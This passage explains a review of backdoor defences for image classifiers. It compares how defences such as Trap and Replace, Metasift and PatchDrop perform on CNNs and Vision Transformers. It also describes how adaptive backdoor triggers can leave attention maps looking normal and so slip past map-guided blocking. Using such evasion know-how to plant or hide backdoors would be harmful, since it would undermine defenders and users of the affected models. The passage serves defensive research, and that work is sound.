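In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences from 2018 to 2025. Most of the defences target image models, and ResNets are by far the most common test models. The researchers then ran 15 defences with their default settings on three CNNs and ViT-B/16, using MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

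One of the clearest differences was in Trap and Replace, a defence that tries to confine the backdoor to a part of the network that the defender can replace. On CIFAR-100, it reduced the average ASR of five attacks from about 75% to about 7% in DenseNet-121, a CNN, but only from about 77% to 51% in the ViT. On MNIST, many defences left the CNNs' clean accuracy almost intact but reduced the ViT's considerably.

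The ViT didn't always do worse. On ImageNet, it was the most accurate of the four architectures after Metasift, a defence that selects a clean subset of the training data. Metasift reduced the ASR to 1% or less in all four and kept clean accuracy between about 66% and 80%. On CIFAR-100, however, it reduced average clean accuracy to about 12%, so how well a defence works can depend as much on the dataset as on the architecture.

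Using default settings makes the comparison fair in one sense, but it may put ViTs at a disadvantage. A learning rate chosen for ResNets could damage a ViT even if the idea behind the defence suits ViTs. Abad and colleagues acknowledge that tuning would probably have improved several defences. Their results show that CNN defences need adjusting for ViTs, but not how well they would work afterwards.

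The review also gives reasons for caution about defences made for ViTs. Over 73% of the papers used MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% used ImageNet. Results can depend on the dataset. PatchDrop, for example, had a lower false alarm rate on CIFAR-10 than on Tiny ImageNet. The PatchDrop paper is also among four papers the review names that did not compare their method with any other defence.

Results can also vary between runs. When Abad and colleagues repeated a BadNets experiment on ResNet-18 ten times, the attack success rate differed widely for more than half of the defences.

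### When the attention map looks normal

Only about 58% of the defences in the review were tested against an attacker who knew how they worked. Map-guided blocking is especially vulnerable to such an attacker because triggers can leave attention maps nearly normal, as AIBA and PASTA both report. The brightest region may then be part of the object, and covering it would reduce clean accuracy while leaving most or all of the trigger in place. A suspicious map is therefore useful evidence of a trigger, but a picture can't be assumed safe just because its map looks normal.

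Other tests may still detect a trigger that doesn't show up on the map. If the trigger determines the prediction, removing it should change the label. A trigger that works in every patch may even be easier for PatchShuffle to detect. As long as the shuffled blocks line up with the ViT's patches, the trigger should still work after being moved, while the object around it becomes unrecognisable.
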